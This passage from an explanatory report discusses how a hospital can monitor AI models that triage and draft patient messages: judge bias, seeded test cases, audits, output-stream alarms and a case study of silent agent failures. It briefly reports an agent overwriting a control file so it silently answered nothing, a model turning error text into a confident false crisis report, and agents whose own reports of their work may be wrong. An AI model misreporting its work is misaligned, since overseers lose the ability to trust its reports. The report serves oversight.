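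An organisation that compares two models needs separate labels for each. Suppose 84% of model A's drafts are good and 80% of model B's, but B's bad drafts are more convincing, so the judge rejects only half of them. The judge passes 82% of B's drafts. If the hospital corrects that figure with the labels from A's drafts, 87% of B's drafts appear to be good, and B looks better than A. Fiedler found this kind of reversal in the biology questions. Shared errors can have a similar effect, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model will pass the wrong answer. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company.

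The correction is almost useless when misses are rare. If the cloud model judged the small model's 9,413 unflagged messages, it would wrongly mark about 3% of them, or 282, as urgent. If the estimate of that 3% rate were off by 0.1 percentage points, the corrected count would change by about 16 misses, twice the real number. Nurses would need to label about 110,000 non-urgent messages to measure the rate that precisely.

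The hospital would do better to have nurses read everything the judge marks. If the cloud model recognised five of the eight misses, the nurses would find those five by reading 287 messages, at a cost of $574.

### Watching the stream itself

Some faults change the overall pattern of a model's output, and software can check for that without knowing which answers are right. The total number of flags is a weak signal of misses, as the new clinic example showed, but counts for each clinic are more useful. If a clinic sends 500 messages a week, the model should flag about 29. A week with no flags would almost certainly mean that something had broken. But if the model missed all five of the clinic's urgent messages and raised its usual false alarms, the count would fall only to about 25, which is well within normal variation.

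The length and variety of a model's output can reveal other faults. A sudden drop in the average length of draft replies may mean that software is cutting them off. Bajaj cites a system whose accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% over five checks while the variety of its output fell 6.5-fold, a change that tracking accuracy alone would have missed.

Bajaj also lists outdated reference material and unannounced provider updates among the causes of silent failure. The hospital can record when each document was last updated and raise an alarm if one is too old. It should also set an alarm for output that fails to arrive, because a job that never runs produces no error message.

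### What a person using the product noticed

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) shows how much these automatic checks can overlook in a working agent. The agent was a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs and sent its results to one user by messaging app. It had 4,286 software tests and 827 further checks. Over eight weeks, Wu recorded 22 failures that the automatic indicators did not show. They stayed hidden for 13 hours to 60 days.

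A person reading the assistant's messages found roughly 70% of the missed errors. The clues were often simple, such as a summary that seemed shallow or a report that hadn't arrived. Wu then spent 30 minutes a week using the product without writing any code, and this kept finding more errors than the automatic checks did.

In one incident, the agent saved notes in a file that the surrounding software used as a control file. The notes caused the model to answer every message with a code meaning that nothing needed attention. Another program removed the code before delivery, so the user received no replies for 13 hours, though every component worked as designed. An alarm for empty replies would probably have caught this within minutes.

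In another failure, a bug put error messages into the notes a model was summarising, and the model turned them into a confident report about a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The message looked normal, so checks on length or delivery would not have caught the error, but a reader who knew the news might have.

The checks could also fail silently. For months, 67 of them had run no code and reported success every time. Wu discovered this by deliberately introducing a fault that a new check was supposed to detect. The hospital can test its alarms in the same way, for example by withholding one clinic's messages from a test copy of the system.

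Wu reviewed 15 incidents and concluded that the existing checks couldn't have fully prevented any of them. In 13 of the 15 cases, the checks added afterwards would block at least half of any further failures of the same kind. So the checks were better at stopping known faults from returning than at finding new ones.

The comparison between people and tests isn't quite fair to tests, because a fault that a test caught never became a silent incident. Wu acknowledges this and warns that the 70% figure may reflect an unusually attentive user. The study covers one system, and its operator classified the incidents with help from an AI model. It is good evidence that a system can pass thousands of tests and still fail seriously, but it doesn't show how often that happens in other systems.

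A person who reads the model's output also can't notice an urgent message the model missed, because the model produces no output for it. A nurse could instead send a test message through the patient portal and see whether anyone replies. This seeded case would test the whole service, including the portal and the queue.

### Which methods suit which tasks

| Task | Methods to use first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
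| Flagging rare urgent messages | Seeded cases, an audit weighted towards doubtful messages, and a check of emergency visits | A small random sample finds too few misses |
| Drafting replies | A model judge, corrected with nurses' labels | Bad drafts are common enough for the correction to work |
| Routing non-urgent messages | A count of messages that departments send back, and a small random audit | Staff notice most errors |
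| Searching for relevant documents | Two readers who search in different ways | The overlap shows roughly how much both have missed |
| Long tasks done by an agent | A comparison of the final records with the agent's claims, and regular use by a person | The agent's own report may be wrong |

For the inbox, the hospital could plant 20 seeds a week, audit 300 unflagged messages and reread the messages of the 60 patients who reached an emergency department. This would cost about $760 a week in nurses' time, compared with about $18,800 for reading every unflagged message. The seeds would give a new estimate of sensitivity every five weeks. The audit and the rereading would supply real misses, which staff could use to keep the seeds realistic.

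### What on-device processing rules out

An on-premises model with a central record allows all of these methods. If the model runs on 200 clinicians' phones and nothing leaves them, most of the methods are impossible. Nobody can draw a random sample from all the messages, send doubtful ones to a second reader or check the results with a central model. The hospital still knows which patients reached an emergency department, but it can't find out what the model's output was for their messages unless the clinician looks it up.

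Seeded cases still work, because they don't need to contain real patients' data. Each phone could run one seed a week and report only the result and the model's version. If all 200 seeds were different, the hospital would know the model's sensitivity on them to within about four percentage points each week. Running the same seed on every phone would add little to running it once, because copies of the same model would mostly give the same answer.

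Phones can also report counts, such as how many messages the model flagged, and clinicians can audit a few of their own unflagged messages. But if clinicians can't share the misses they find, the hospital can't add those misses to its seeds. As patients change how they write, the seeds will become less realistic, and the model may keep scoring 92% on them while it misses more of the real emergencies.
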